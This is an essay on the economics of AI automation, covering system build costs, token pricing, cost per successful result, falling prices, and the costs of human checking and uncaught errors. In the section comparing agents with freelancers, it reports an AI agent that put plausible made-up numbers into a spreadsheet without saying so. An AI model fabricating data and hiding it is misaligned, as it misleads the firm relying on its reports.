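Doing everything once a year would cost about $38,000, less than a third of the $122,840 for bare-bones upkeep, even though it includes new data. The five-year total would then fall to about $337,000. In Cruickshank and Kohtz's full example, the brigade also takes the system to a major training center and to one or two exercises a year, which brings the yearly cost to roughly $91,000 to $107,000. They warn that their hours are illustrative, but upkeep does seem to depend on how often conditions change, so a camera above an indoor conveyor belt may need much less of it than one on a tank.

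Building can also cost much less. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) describes a student team at Purdue University that rebuilt seven published vision models for about $105,000, or $15,000 each. Google, which sponsored the team, uses the models in its products. The cost was low partly because some students worked for a thesis instead of pay, and it excludes the work of fitting a model to a particular firm's task. Still, it shows that modeling can be a small part of the cost of a build that totals $165,000 or more.

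Svanberg and colleagues acknowledged that an existing model may already suit a task, which would remove some of the costs. They doubted that this would become the norm, because outside developers haven't seen most firms' own products and records. The $720,000 is best read as the cost of a modest in-house project. A firm could spend far less if its engineers maintain ten systems at once or if it can use a model without changing it. But the figure excludes the cost of data, which many firms would have to pay for.

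### Three assumptions that matter

About 40 percent of the vision tasks need an accuracy above 95 percent, but the power law was fitted to data with no cases that accurate, so the study had to extrapolate for these tasks. In response, Svanberg and colleagues tried curves from other research. They reported no substantial change in the main results, although they describe the possible effects as more serious when discussing the study's limitations.

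Thompson and colleagues held back six projects to test their equation, and three of them had an accuracy above 95 percent. All three did better than predicted:

| Project | Labeled images | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific, first system | 50,100 | 4% | 3% |
| Boston Scientific, second system | 61,000 | 4% | 1% |
| IBM | 61,000 | 5% | 1% |

The gap between 4 percent and 1 percent matters because, according to the equation, reaching 1 percent on the second Boston Scientific task would take about 5 billion images, and the company used 61,000. Three projects are too few to settle the matter, and the equation predicted far too few errors for a task at the gem-technology company Navtech, where 45 percent of the answers were wrong. The published prediction for that task was 1 percent, though the equation itself gives about 10. Still, if the three accurate projects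 are at all typical, the study greatly overstated the cost of data for exacting tasks, and the 23 percent figure was too low even in 2024.

Svanberg and colleagues assumed a uniform engineering cost on the grounds that it reflects the engineering process more than the particular task. That seems doubtful, since a camera over a conveyor belt needs less work than a system that reads medical scans inside a hospital's software. But the error may have only a small effect on the total. If half of the tasks really cost a quarter as much and the other half four times as much, the share worth automating would rise by about 14 points in the first group and fall by about 14 in the second. The average would stay near 23 percent, so the estimate would be roughly right about how many tasks to automate, though wrong about which ones.

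An error in the typical cost would not cancel out like this, and the typical cost is based on one project. Li and colleagues used the same project in their 2026 follow-up and raised its costs in line with wages, to $2.14 million to build the system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. Their adjustment starts from early 2018, so the staffing predates AI coding tools like the one Backman used. The number of engineers such a project needs may have changed more since then than engineers' pay.

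The study also assumed that a firm would build a system exactly as accurate as an acceptable worker. Svanberg and colleagues argued that a less accurate system couldn't replace anyone, and that a more accurate one would cost so much more that firms would first build one that matched the worker. They relied on earlier work, including *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), which projected that cutting the error rate on a standard image test to 5 percent would take 100,000 times more computing, even on its more optimistic model.

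The argument works for deciding when software can take over an entire task. It leaves out systems that do part of a task, which the 2026 follow-up added, and benefits other than saved labor. IBM Institute for Business Value's *How to create business value with AI* describes a vision system at IFFCO-Tokio, an Indian insurer, that identifies damaged car parts and estimates the cost of repair. A human assessor stays involved, yet the project paid for itself in less than a year because settlement costs fell by 40 percent. This is a success story from a company that sells AI services, so it is weak evidence about the average project. But a comparison of wages with system costs would have left out most of the gain.

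Requiring a system only to match a minimally acceptable worker can also make automation look more worthwhile than it is. Survey respondents gave the worst error rate that an employer would tolerate, and most workers presumably do better than that. A firm that replaces a good inspector with a barely acceptable system saves the wages but gets more mistakes, and the study leaves out the cost of those extra mistakes.

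### The cost of reorganizing work

The engineering budget includes only about $5,000 for the subject expert's time over the six-month build, and nothing for retraining the staff whose work will change or redesigning their procedures. Research on earlier computing suggests that this can be a serious omission.

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied large American computer users as networks of smaller machines began to replace mainframes. The new equipment was cheaper for many purposes, but buyers had to rewrite programs, change procedures and work out what the new machines were good for. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this work co-invention, because users have to do some inventing of their own before a general technology becomes useful to them. Sites with complex custom software tended to move later because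 they had the most to redo, and cheaper hardware did little to reduce the cost of that work.

Co-invention also distorts the measurement of productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that national statistics count a computer as an investment but mostly ignore the hours that staff spend reorganizing work around it. While firms are reorganizing, those hours look like labor that produces nothing, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later the new procedures raise output, and measured growth is too high because the statistics never recorded the investment behind it. Over time, the error dips and then climbs, like the letter J. The paper estimates that counting the unrecorded investment tied to computer hardware and software would put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure.

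A single firm can make the same mistake in its own accounts. The hours that staff spend in meetings and training appear under payroll, so the AI project looks cheaper than it is. Suppose reorganizing the accounts department costs another $60,000, as much as building the invoice system. The break-even volume is then 19,700 invoices a year, the same as if the build cost had doubled. If the firm also saves nothing in the first of the three years, while staff learn the new procedure, the break-even volume rises to about 29,600.

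Not all of this cost belongs to the first system, however, because a firm that has put its records in order and trained its staff can reuse the records and training for the next task, which should then cost less to automate. Large firms have more such tasks to spread the cost over. That may be one reason why 250 companies accounted for 85 percent of private US spending on software developed in-house between 2009 and 2018, according to figures from Bessen and Wang cited by Brookings.

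## Estimating the cost of each run

Once a firm has built a system, each further use adds the running cost, c. The invoice example put it at $0.20 without saying where the money goes. AI companies mostly charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The running cost of one accepted result is therefore

price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per accepted result

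Since 2023, the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly, while firms have used more tokens per task.

### From tokens to a bill

Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers bill this reasoning at the higher output price even though it doesn't appear in the answer.

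Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written (invented prices). Reading a 3,000-token invoice and returning 500 tokens of data then costs 1.1 cents.

An AI agent costs more. It is a model that works in a loop, taking an action such as looking up a supplier, reading the result and choosing the next action. At each step it normally rereads everything that came before. Suppose the agent starts with the same 3,000 tokens and takes 12 steps, each of which adds 750 tokens, 250 written by the model and 500 returned by the firm's software. In total it reads 85,500 tokens and writes 3,000, which costs $0.20. An agent that needs 24 steps costs $0.62, about three times as much, because each step has more to reread than the one before.

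Providers usually charge less for text that the model has read recently, which they keep in a cache. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had several agents write training exercises for other models. The cache never engaged for one agent, GLM-5.3, and its bill came to $746.55. *AutoDataBench* estimates that the bill would have been $168.20 with the other agents' typical cache use.

Agents also take different routes to the same result. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, said that one run of a task can cost up to 30 times as much as another, as Estrada reported in *McKinsey* (2026). A few expensive runs can therefore make up most of the average cost. If one invoice in ten cost 30 times the usual $0.20, the average would be $0.78, and the break-even volume would rise from 12,200 invoices a year to about 15,600. A spending limit on each run would prevent most of this increase, but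 it would leave some invoices unfinished.

### The cost of a correct result

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined price and reliability in one measure. If C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds, the cost-of-pass is

v = C / R

If every attempt independently has the same chance R of success, a firm needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success. A model that costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.50. One that costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.25, so the second model costs less per success despite its higher price per attempt.

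Erol and colleagues calculated this for ten models released between mid-2024 and early 2025. They assumed that a human expert would do any problem on which the expert was cheaper than the model. Some of the resulting costs per problem were:

| Model | Adding two-digit numbers | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, a small model | $0.000054 | $14.67 |
| GPT-4o, a large model | $0.0023 | $14.01 |
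| o1, a reasoning model | $0.019 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model | $0.0011 | $2.03 |

For addition, o1 cost about 350 times as much as GPT-4o mini, with no useful benefit. On the competition problems, o1 cut the cost by four fifths, presumably because most of them still needed the expert when GPT-4o mini was used. All four models are obsolete, but token price alone is probably still a poor way to choose a model. Erol and colleagues also tested two popular ways of spending more tokens on a problem: taking a majority vote over several answers and asking the model to revise its own work. In most cases, neither improved accuracy enough to justify its cost.

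The formula depends on retries being independent, which they often aren't. A model that can't read a supplier's handwriting will probably fail on the tenth attempt as well. If it always succeeds on 80 percent of invoices and never on the rest, the average success rate is 80 percent, but retrying wastes money. Erol and colleagues dealt with this by calculating the cost separately for each problem. A firm could do the same for each type of invoice.

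The measure also leaves out the cost of recognizing a success. That is reasonable for test questions with known answers, but the correct answer for an invoice isn't known in advance. If having the clerk check each attempt costs $0.67, the cost per success is $7.20 for the cheap model above and $1.09 for the better one, so the difference between them grows from twofold to more than sixfold.

Some published costs include failures. *AutoDataBench* counted the cost of rejected exercises as part of the cost of those that passed. On that basis, a usable exercise cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same quality score, but one cost 2.3 times as much per usable exercise as the other.

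### How fast prices are falling

The fastest well-documented decline in the cost of AI is in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. The paper tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

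The rate of decline varies by task and over time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to about 4.7-fold two years later. Other estimates also vary widely. The consultancy CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the decline at about thirtyfold in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines in cost-of-pass of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

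*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline. Adjusted for the models' ability, the list price of a token fell by about 40 percent (1.7-fold) a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The central estimate ranged from 29 to 59 percent depending on how Zhu handled errors in measuring ability. The whole decline took place in 2025.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, whichever model achieved it and however few tokens it used. Zhu looked at prices across the whole market and left out the number of tokens. When Zhu tried to include it, there was too little data to show whether the cost of a completed task had risen or fallen. Zhu also found that the price of any one model falls only about 7 percent a year, because the improvement comes from new models that sell for about as much as the ones they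 surpass.

So the saving depends on how the firm chooses its models. If its invoices stay the same and it keeps switching to the cheapest model that can read them, its costs may fall at something like Epoch's rate. If it never changes models, it saves almost nothing. If it always buys the best model available, it gets better work for roughly the same price per token, so its bill doesn't fall.

### Why company bills rose in 2026

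A company's bill also depends on how many tasks it gives to AI and how much computing it uses on each. If the price of a token falls by 40 percent while tokens per task rise fivefold and the number of tasks triples, the bill is nine times as high (0.6 × 5 × 3). Hämäläinen gave a similar explanation for rising bills, saying that software agents repeatedly inspect and rewrite entire codebases and produce far more code than a developer would normally touch. He added that AI vendors keep some of the efficiency gains as higher margins.

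Changes in pricing plans also raised bills. In *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't*, Murphy (2026) describes Pylon, a customer-support software company that expected its yearly Anthropic bill to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million when it passed 150 users. It would have to move from a plan that included usage to one that billed tokens separately, so the bill would rise even without a surge in use. At 150 users, the bill would rise from about $2,700 to $9,300 a person. Murphy, who runs an AI translation company, argues that many firms adopted AI on introductory terms like these and are now learning the full price.

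In spring 2026 there were also reports that AI cost some companies more than their staff. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) collects several of these reports, but only two people in it compare the cost directly with pay. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told *Axios* that computing cost his team far more than its employees. His team works on deep learning, so much of that computing probably goes into research on AI models, which nobody could do by hand. Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, told *The New York Times* that he probably spent more than his salary on Anthropic's Claude.

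Neither remark compares the cost of the same work done with and without AI. If an engineer who earns $150,000 uses another $150,000 of tokens and gets three times as much done, each piece of work costs a third less, but if the engineer gets no more done, it costs twice as much. The quotations don't show which case is closer to the truth. Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for 2026 by late April, according to *The Information*. This shows that Uber underestimated how much they would use AI, but they may still have used it well.

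Some of the spending had little to do with getting work done. The *Times* described "tokenmaxxing", in which technology workers compete to use the most tokens, with some monthly bills above $150,000. Landymore adds that Meta bases its performance reviews partly on how much AI employees use, which gives them a reason to use more. A firm estimating c should leave such spending out, since the task doesn't require it.

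### People and machines on the same task

A better comparison gives people and machines the same work. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, set 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, and hired 48 freelancers, three for each task. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

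However, the four agent setups in the study had success rates 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers', and the dollar figures are for all attempts, including failed ones. If the Claude version succeeded half as often as people, two attempts would cost $4.78, still a fifth of the human price. But this again assumes that someone notices the failures. One agent couldn't extract the figures from scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so, which an accounts department might not discover for months.

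Belotti and colleagues chose tasks where success is easy to recognize. Experimental economists often pay people to do small chores, such as adding numbers or decoding letters, to measure effort. They gave eight of these chores to 23 models, 20 times each. The most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82.5 percent of the answers right at a cost of less than $0.25 for 20 attempts, so a correct answer cost about 1.5 cents at most. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 78 percent of the time, at about a fifth of a cent per correct answer. A human participant would typically earn at least 25 cents.

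The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between chores. The models got every addition right, but only 25 percent of the sudokus and 27 percent of the problems that involved counting zeros in a grid. Using the best model for each chore raised accuracy to 93.1 percent, so a firm with several kinds of task may want several models.

Comparisons with low-wage labor are harder to find. *AlphaEval* (2026) describes a method for valuing the same task at American and Beijing wages, which multiplies the hours a professional would need by local pay. The studies above allow a rough comparison. A freelancer who charged $4.78, about a fifth of the average in Wang and colleagues' study, would cost as much as the Claude agent with its retries and would probably do better work. For the small chores, people could match the most accurate models on price only if their pay fell by about 94 percent, to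 1.5 cents an answer. Cheap labor abroad may therefore be a serious alternative for office work that agents often get wrong, but much less so for simple, standardized chores.

### How cost grows with the length of a task

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether agents lose their price advantage on longer tasks. He used a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing the longest software task each model could complete in 50% of attempts at a given budget. Task length is the time a human engineer would need. Dividing the budget by that length gives an hourly cost to compare with the engineer's, which was about $120.

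At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but the cost rose steeply near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its cost per task rose from about $10 to $240. An engineer would have cost $90 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, which was the limit of its ability.

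Ord warned that the prices of the OpenAI models were estimates based on an older model and might be several times too high. The method probably also overstates the cost of a typical task, because the budget has to be large enough for the longest tasks a model completes, and many shorter ones will use only a fraction of it. Ord called the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate, which seems about right for the models of 2025.

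Even at a constant hourly cost per attempt, failures can make long tasks expensive. *Agent economics* uses an earlier finding of Ord's that agents seem to fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks then succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. If H is the length at which it succeeds half the time, g its cost per hour of human work attempted, and t the length of the task, the cost-of-pass is

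g × t × 2^(t/H)

A person who costs w an hour would charge w × t. The agent is cheaper as long as

t < H × log₂(w/g)

The table uses $120 an hour for the engineer, an invented $6 for the agent and an H of one hour.

| Length of task | Agent's success rate | Agent's cost per success | Engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $12 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $48 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 6% | $384 | $480 |
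| 5 hours | 3% | $960 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | $12,288 | $960 |

The agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 4.3 hours. Making it ten times cheaper would raise that limit by only 3.3 hours, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the price, whereas doubling H would double the limit. Reliability therefore matters much more than price for long tasks. Splitting the work also lowers the cost. If the firm could check the agent's work after every hour and repeat only the failed parts, an eight-hour task would cost $96 plus the cost of checking.

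A task that takes a person many hours can cost very little to run on an AI agent. *Buildrix* (2026) tested agents on eight building-engineering tasks, such as predicting when rooms will be occupied, that engineers said had taken them between 8 and 160 hours. An agent's run took 9 minutes and cost $0.58 on average, and no task averaged more than $1.22. The agents matched or beat the engineer on three of the eight tasks. This was a small pilot, but the costs are so low that the price of computing could hardly affect the decision to automate, which depends instead on whether the firm can use the result.

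That remains an obstacle even for the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 the group tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Whether price affects how much firms use AI

The cost of running a task seems to matter less in firms' decisions to automate it than what the models can do and how much the work is worth. In September 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* examined customers who use API access to connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Their most common tasks tended to cost more than the rarer ones, and the report described the evidence for price sensitivity as weak.

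This compares different tasks at one set of prices. Coding uses many tokens but is valuable, so firms may buy a lot of it despite the price, and they might buy even more if it were cheaper. A stronger test would change the price of one task and observe how customers respond. In a follow-up, Anthropic (2026) again found that API customers mostly used its models to automate work, but that finding doesn't show how price affects use.

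Firms do seem to respond to price in other ways. Pylon began setting spending limits and requiring approval for extra use when it saw what its new plan would cost. Zhu found signs that price influences which model people choose. For 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, the ability-adjusted price fell at an annual rate of 86 percent in 2025 with all models weighted equally, and 95 percent with popular models weighted more heavily. Users may have been moving toward better value, though the two estimates' margins of error overlap. Price may well have little effect on whether a firm automates a valuable task but a large effect on which model it uses.

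### When running cost decides the matter

In most of the comparisons above, a single attempt by a machine costs a small fraction of what a person would:

| Task | Machine, per attempt | Person | Machine's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chores, best models (Belotti and colleagues) | under $0.013 | $0.25 | at most 5% |
| Office tasks, GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | $0.94 | $24.79 | 4% |
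| Office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 (Wang and colleagues) | $2.39 | $24.79 | 10% |
| 45-minute software tasks, GPT-5 (Ord) | $10 | $90 | 11% |
| Two-hour software tasks, GPT-5 (Ord) | $240 | $240 | 100% |
| Building engineering (*Buildrix*), at $120 an hour | $0.58 | $960 or more | under 0.1% |

A firm can afford to pay at most h − r − e for a run, which is the human cost minus the costs of checking and errors. For the invoices this limit is $2.83, so a $0.20 run hardly affects the break-even volume. A $2.00 run would raise that volume to 38,400 invoices, because the firm would save only $0.83 on each one.

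Running cost can easily determine whether automation pays when the human work is very cheap, because wages are low or the task takes only seconds. A clerk paid $40 an hour who takes 5 seconds to sort an email into the right folder costs 5.6 cents per email. A single model call at 1.1 cents might be worth it, but an agent at 20 cents would lose money on every email.

The running cost also matters at very high volumes, because a small saving on each run adds up. With ten million invoices a year, the fixed cost comes to a third of a cent per invoice, and reducing the running cost from 20 cents to 10 would save $1 million a year. A firm with that many invoices has good reason to pay engineers to reduce the number of steps the agent takes, or to have the model write an ordinary program that handles routine invoices without using the model.

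How long a task stays too expensive to automate depends on which price trend applies to it. The $0.20 agent would have to become 3.6 times cheaper to match the cost of the clerk who sorts emails, even if checking were free and the agent made no extra errors. That would take about six months at the rate Roodman and Bye measured, but two and a half years at Zhu's.

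## Pricing errors and checking

A model call usually costs far less than the work it replaces, so the checking cost r and the error cost e often matter more to the decision to automate. A firm can trade one against the other, since longer staff review costs more but lets fewer mistakes through.

### The expected cost of one use

Let q be the chance that the machine's output is wrong and x the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. A review costs u, fixing a caught error costs f, and an error that nobody catches costs λ. The expected cost of one use is

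c + u + q × x × f + q × (1 − x) × λ

r is the sum of u and q × x × f. The last term is e, as long as q counts only errors that the worker would not have made.

In the invoice example, one invoice in a hundred still went wrong after the clerk's one-minute check. Suppose the system misreads 5 in 100 and the clerk catches 4 of them (these numbers are also invented). Redoing those 4 by hand costs $4.00 each, or $0.16 when spread over all the invoices, which the example left out. The cost per invoice is then

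$0.20 + $0.67 + $0.16 + $0.50 = $1.53

The saving falls from $2.63 to $2.47, and the break-even volume rises from 12,200 invoices a year to about 12,900.

Checking every output costs more than automation saves if

u > h − c − q × x × f − q × (1 − x) × λ

For the invoices, the right-hand side is $3.14, which pays for about 4.7 minutes of the clerk's time. If the review took five minutes and caught no more errors, the firm would lose money on every invoice.

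Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, applied a similar test to security operations centers, where analysts investigate signs of possible attacks on a company's computers. They assumed that an analyst with AI needs 75 percent of the usual time, including the time to check the answer. If the answer is wrong, the analyst finds out only at the end and starts again, which takes 175 percent of the usual time in total. With a model that is right with probability E, the average time as a share of the usual time is

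0.75 × E + 1.75 × (1 − E) = 1.75 − E

A model that is right 75 percent of the time therefore saves nothing. At 92 percent accuracy it cuts costs by 17 percent, and at 58 percent it raises them by 17 percent. Most of the setups that Casoria and colleagues simulated lost money, and the price of tokens made little difference. Their accuracy figures come from multiple-choice tests of models that are often obsolete, so the formula is more useful than the finding that most setups lose money.

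### When to skip the check

Without a check, one use costs c + q × λ. Subtracting the cost with a check shows that reviewing pays when

q × x × (λ − f) > u

For the invoices, the left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.8 × $46, or $1.84, and the review costs $0.67. The firm should stop checking if the system misreads fewer than about 1.8 invoices in 100, or if a missed error costs less than about $21.

If all the invoices look alike, the firm should check every one when a check prevents more loss than it costs, and otherwise check none. Checking only some of them makes sense when the invoices differ. The firm might then check only large invoices, or only those that the system marks as doubtful.

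A firm can also use a random sample to measure q. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the number of consecutive clean results a firm needs to be 95 percent confident that checking no longer pays is about 3 divided by the threshold error rate. At a threshold of 1.8 percent, the firm needs about 165 carefully checked invoices in a row without an error.

### Raising the loss to $5,000

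Suppose a missed error costs $5,000 instead of $50, perhaps because the money goes to a fraudster. The table compares the cost of one invoice under four policies.

| Policy | Loss of $50 | Loss of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| AI without a check | $2.70 | $250.20 |
| AI with a one-minute check | $1.53 | $51.03 |
| AI with a check of the best length | $1.52 | $3.47 |

With a one-minute check, the system now loses $47 on every invoice. The firm could skip the check only if the system misread fewer than 1 invoice in 6,000, and establishing that would take about 18,000 invoices read without an error.

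The last row uses a model of checking from Lijo, who borrowed it from the theory of searching for lost objects. Each minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. If one minute leaves a fifth of them, two minutes leave a twenty-fifth. The reviewer should stop when further checking would cost more than the losses it prevents. If each error costs $50, the reviewer should stop after about a minute. If each error costs $5,000, the reviewer should stop after about four minutes, when fewer than 1 invoice in 10,000 still goes wrong. The firm then saves only $0.53 per invoice, so it needs about 60,000 invoices a year to break even.

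The model overstates the benefit of checking, because a clerk cannot detect some errors however long they look. If 2 percent of the wrong results are undetectable, 1 invoice in 1,000 goes wrong however much review it gets. Averaged over all invoices, these errors cost $5.00 per invoice, which is more than doing the whole job by hand.

A more accurate system doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the error rate spends less time checking a better system, and the same number of errors get through. If the invoice system made a tenth as many errors, the four-minute check would shrink to about two and a half minutes. The number of missed errors falls only when the system becomes so accurate that checking stops.

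Trusting a system too much makes the work look cheaper than it is. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When its instructions put the error rate at a tenth of the true level, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and the share of briefs with an undetected wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5 percent. A manager who measured only time would have preferred the reviewer that checked less. The experiment didn't involve people, who may behave differently.

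### Choosing a model by the price of a mistake

A firm can also pay for a better model instead of more checking. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, proposed choosing between models by putting a dollar value on each way that a query can go badly. The total cost of a query is

C + λ_E × (chance of a mistake) + λ_L × (delay) + λ_A × (chance of no answer)

C is what the firm pays for the query. The price of error, λ_E, is what the firm would pay to avoid one mistake, and λ_L is what it would pay to get the answer a second sooner. The price of abstention, λ_A, is what it would pay to keep the model from declining to answer. For an invoice, λ_A would be about $4.00, because the clerk would have to do the work if the model declined.

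If delay and abstention don't matter, the more expensive of two models is the better buy once a mistake costs more than

(extra cost per query) / (reduction in the error rate)

Suppose one model costs a tenth of a cent and is wrong 40 percent of the time, while another costs 5 cents and is wrong 10 percent of the time. The expensive model is worth its price once a mistake costs more than about 16 cents.

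Zellinger and Thomson compared three reasoning models with three that don't reason at length before answering, using 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a standard mathematics test. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes, but each question cost 10 to 100 times as much and took up to ten times as long. They became the better buy once a mistake cost more than $0.01, according to the paper's abstract, or $0.20, according to its results section and chart. Both thresholds are very low. A mistake that only requires a person to redo five minutes of work costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

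The threshold is much higher when somebody is waiting. With delay priced at up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice once a mistake cost more than $10, but at $10 a minute that threshold rose to $100.

They also tested cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to an expensive one if its confidence is low. Sending every question to the expensive model was usually better once a mistake cost more than $0.10, again assuming that delay cost nothing. When delay cost $0.50 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. One cascade did better than the expensive model alone even at $10,000 a mistake. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, answered the questions poorly but was unusually good at detecting its own wrong answers. The same model also graded the answers for the study, which may have inflated its results, although Zellinger and Thomson think this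 effect was small.

They concluded from these results that firms automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available. That is a broad conclusion to draw from mathematics questions with numerical answers, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. The experiments also put no price on abstention and leave out human review, which would catch some of the cheap model's mistakes and so weaken the case for the expensive one.

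The price of error is also hard to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson started from a malpractice payout of $500,000. They assumed one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of lawsuits, and one error per 100 diagnoses:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

They also describe the price as about $1,000. Either way, the estimate covers what a lawsuit costs the doctor or hospital and omits the harm to patients who never sue.

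### Whether newer models change the thresholds

The study used models and prices from June 2025. Newer models reduce both the extra cost of a better model and the number of mistakes it avoids, so the threshold could move in either direction. On the small chores that Belotti and colleagues gave to 2026 models, the most accurate models cost up to about 1.1 cents more per attempt than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and were right 4.5 percentage points more often. They were worth the extra money once a mistake cost more than about 24 cents. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but this threshold is still far below the cost of most office errors.

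Buying the most powerful model doesn't pay when that model isn't more accurate at the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) had models grade software tests and found an average error of 6.07 percent for GPT-4o mini and 6.16 percent for GPT-5 at high effort. GPT-5 at that setting cost 78 times as much, so it would not be worth buying for this task however much an error cost.

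A cheap model can also be the better choice when software can compare several answers to each small step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the cost of solving a puzzle of more than a million moves when a model answers each move several times and software picks the answer by vote. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost, although o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move. A firm should therefore measure accuracy on its own work before it pays for a stronger model.

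### Whether checking becomes the main constraint

As the cost of doing a task falls, checking makes up a larger share of the total. If the invoice system were instant, free and perfect, but the clerk still checked each result for a minute, the work would go only six times faster. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on professional tasks, and OpenAI described them in its announcement as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. As Lijo notes, the paper itself reported a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviewed the output and redid whatever failed. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

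Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this argument to the whole economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but verification depends on scarce human time. The cost of verifying a task is

w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes for a mistake to show itself, and S is the expert's experience. A firm verifies the work only if this cost is below its verification budget, B, the most it would pay for safety. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, firms have a reason to use the machine anyway and leave its work unchecked.

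Much of the argument depends on the delay t. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, but an investor may need years to discover that a startup was a bad choice. Catalini and colleagues multiply the whole delay by the expert's wage because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. This seems a crude way to measure the cost, since the expert does other work in the meantime.

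Delay in finding an error also raises λ, because the error can repeat. Suppose the system misreads one supplier's bills at a cost of $50 each, and 20 of them arrive every week. The firm loses $1,000 if it notices after a week and $13,000 if it notices at a quarterly audit.

Checking also requires expertise. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that generative AI's mistakes look correct to anyone who doesn't know the subject. In their theoretical model, a firm that automates front-line work therefore hires fewer workers but requires them to know more. If the invoice check needed an accountant at $80 an hour instead of the clerk, the review would cost $1.33 instead of $0.67. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experts, so qualified reviewers may become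 scarcer.

Using another AI model as the reviewer may not solve the problem. Suppose an AI check costs $0.05 per invoice and replaces the clerk's review. If it catches 80 percent of the errors, the total cost per invoice falls from $1.53 to $0.91. But if it makes many of the same mistakes as the first model and catches only 40 percent, the total rises to $1.83, and the clerk is the better choice.

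The argument is weakest for tasks with a reliable automatic check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and give mathematical proofs as an example, because you can confirm a proof is valid without knowing how the AI found it. Their other example, protein folding, is less convincing because confirming a predicted structure can require a laboratory experiment.

Even a perfect check leaves some work for people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates the effort of verifying an answer from the effort of specifying what is wanted. An AI agent can use software tests to find out that its program is wrong, then try again without help. Human effort then hardly grows with the amount of work for routine bug fixes, but somebody must still decide what a new kind of program should do.

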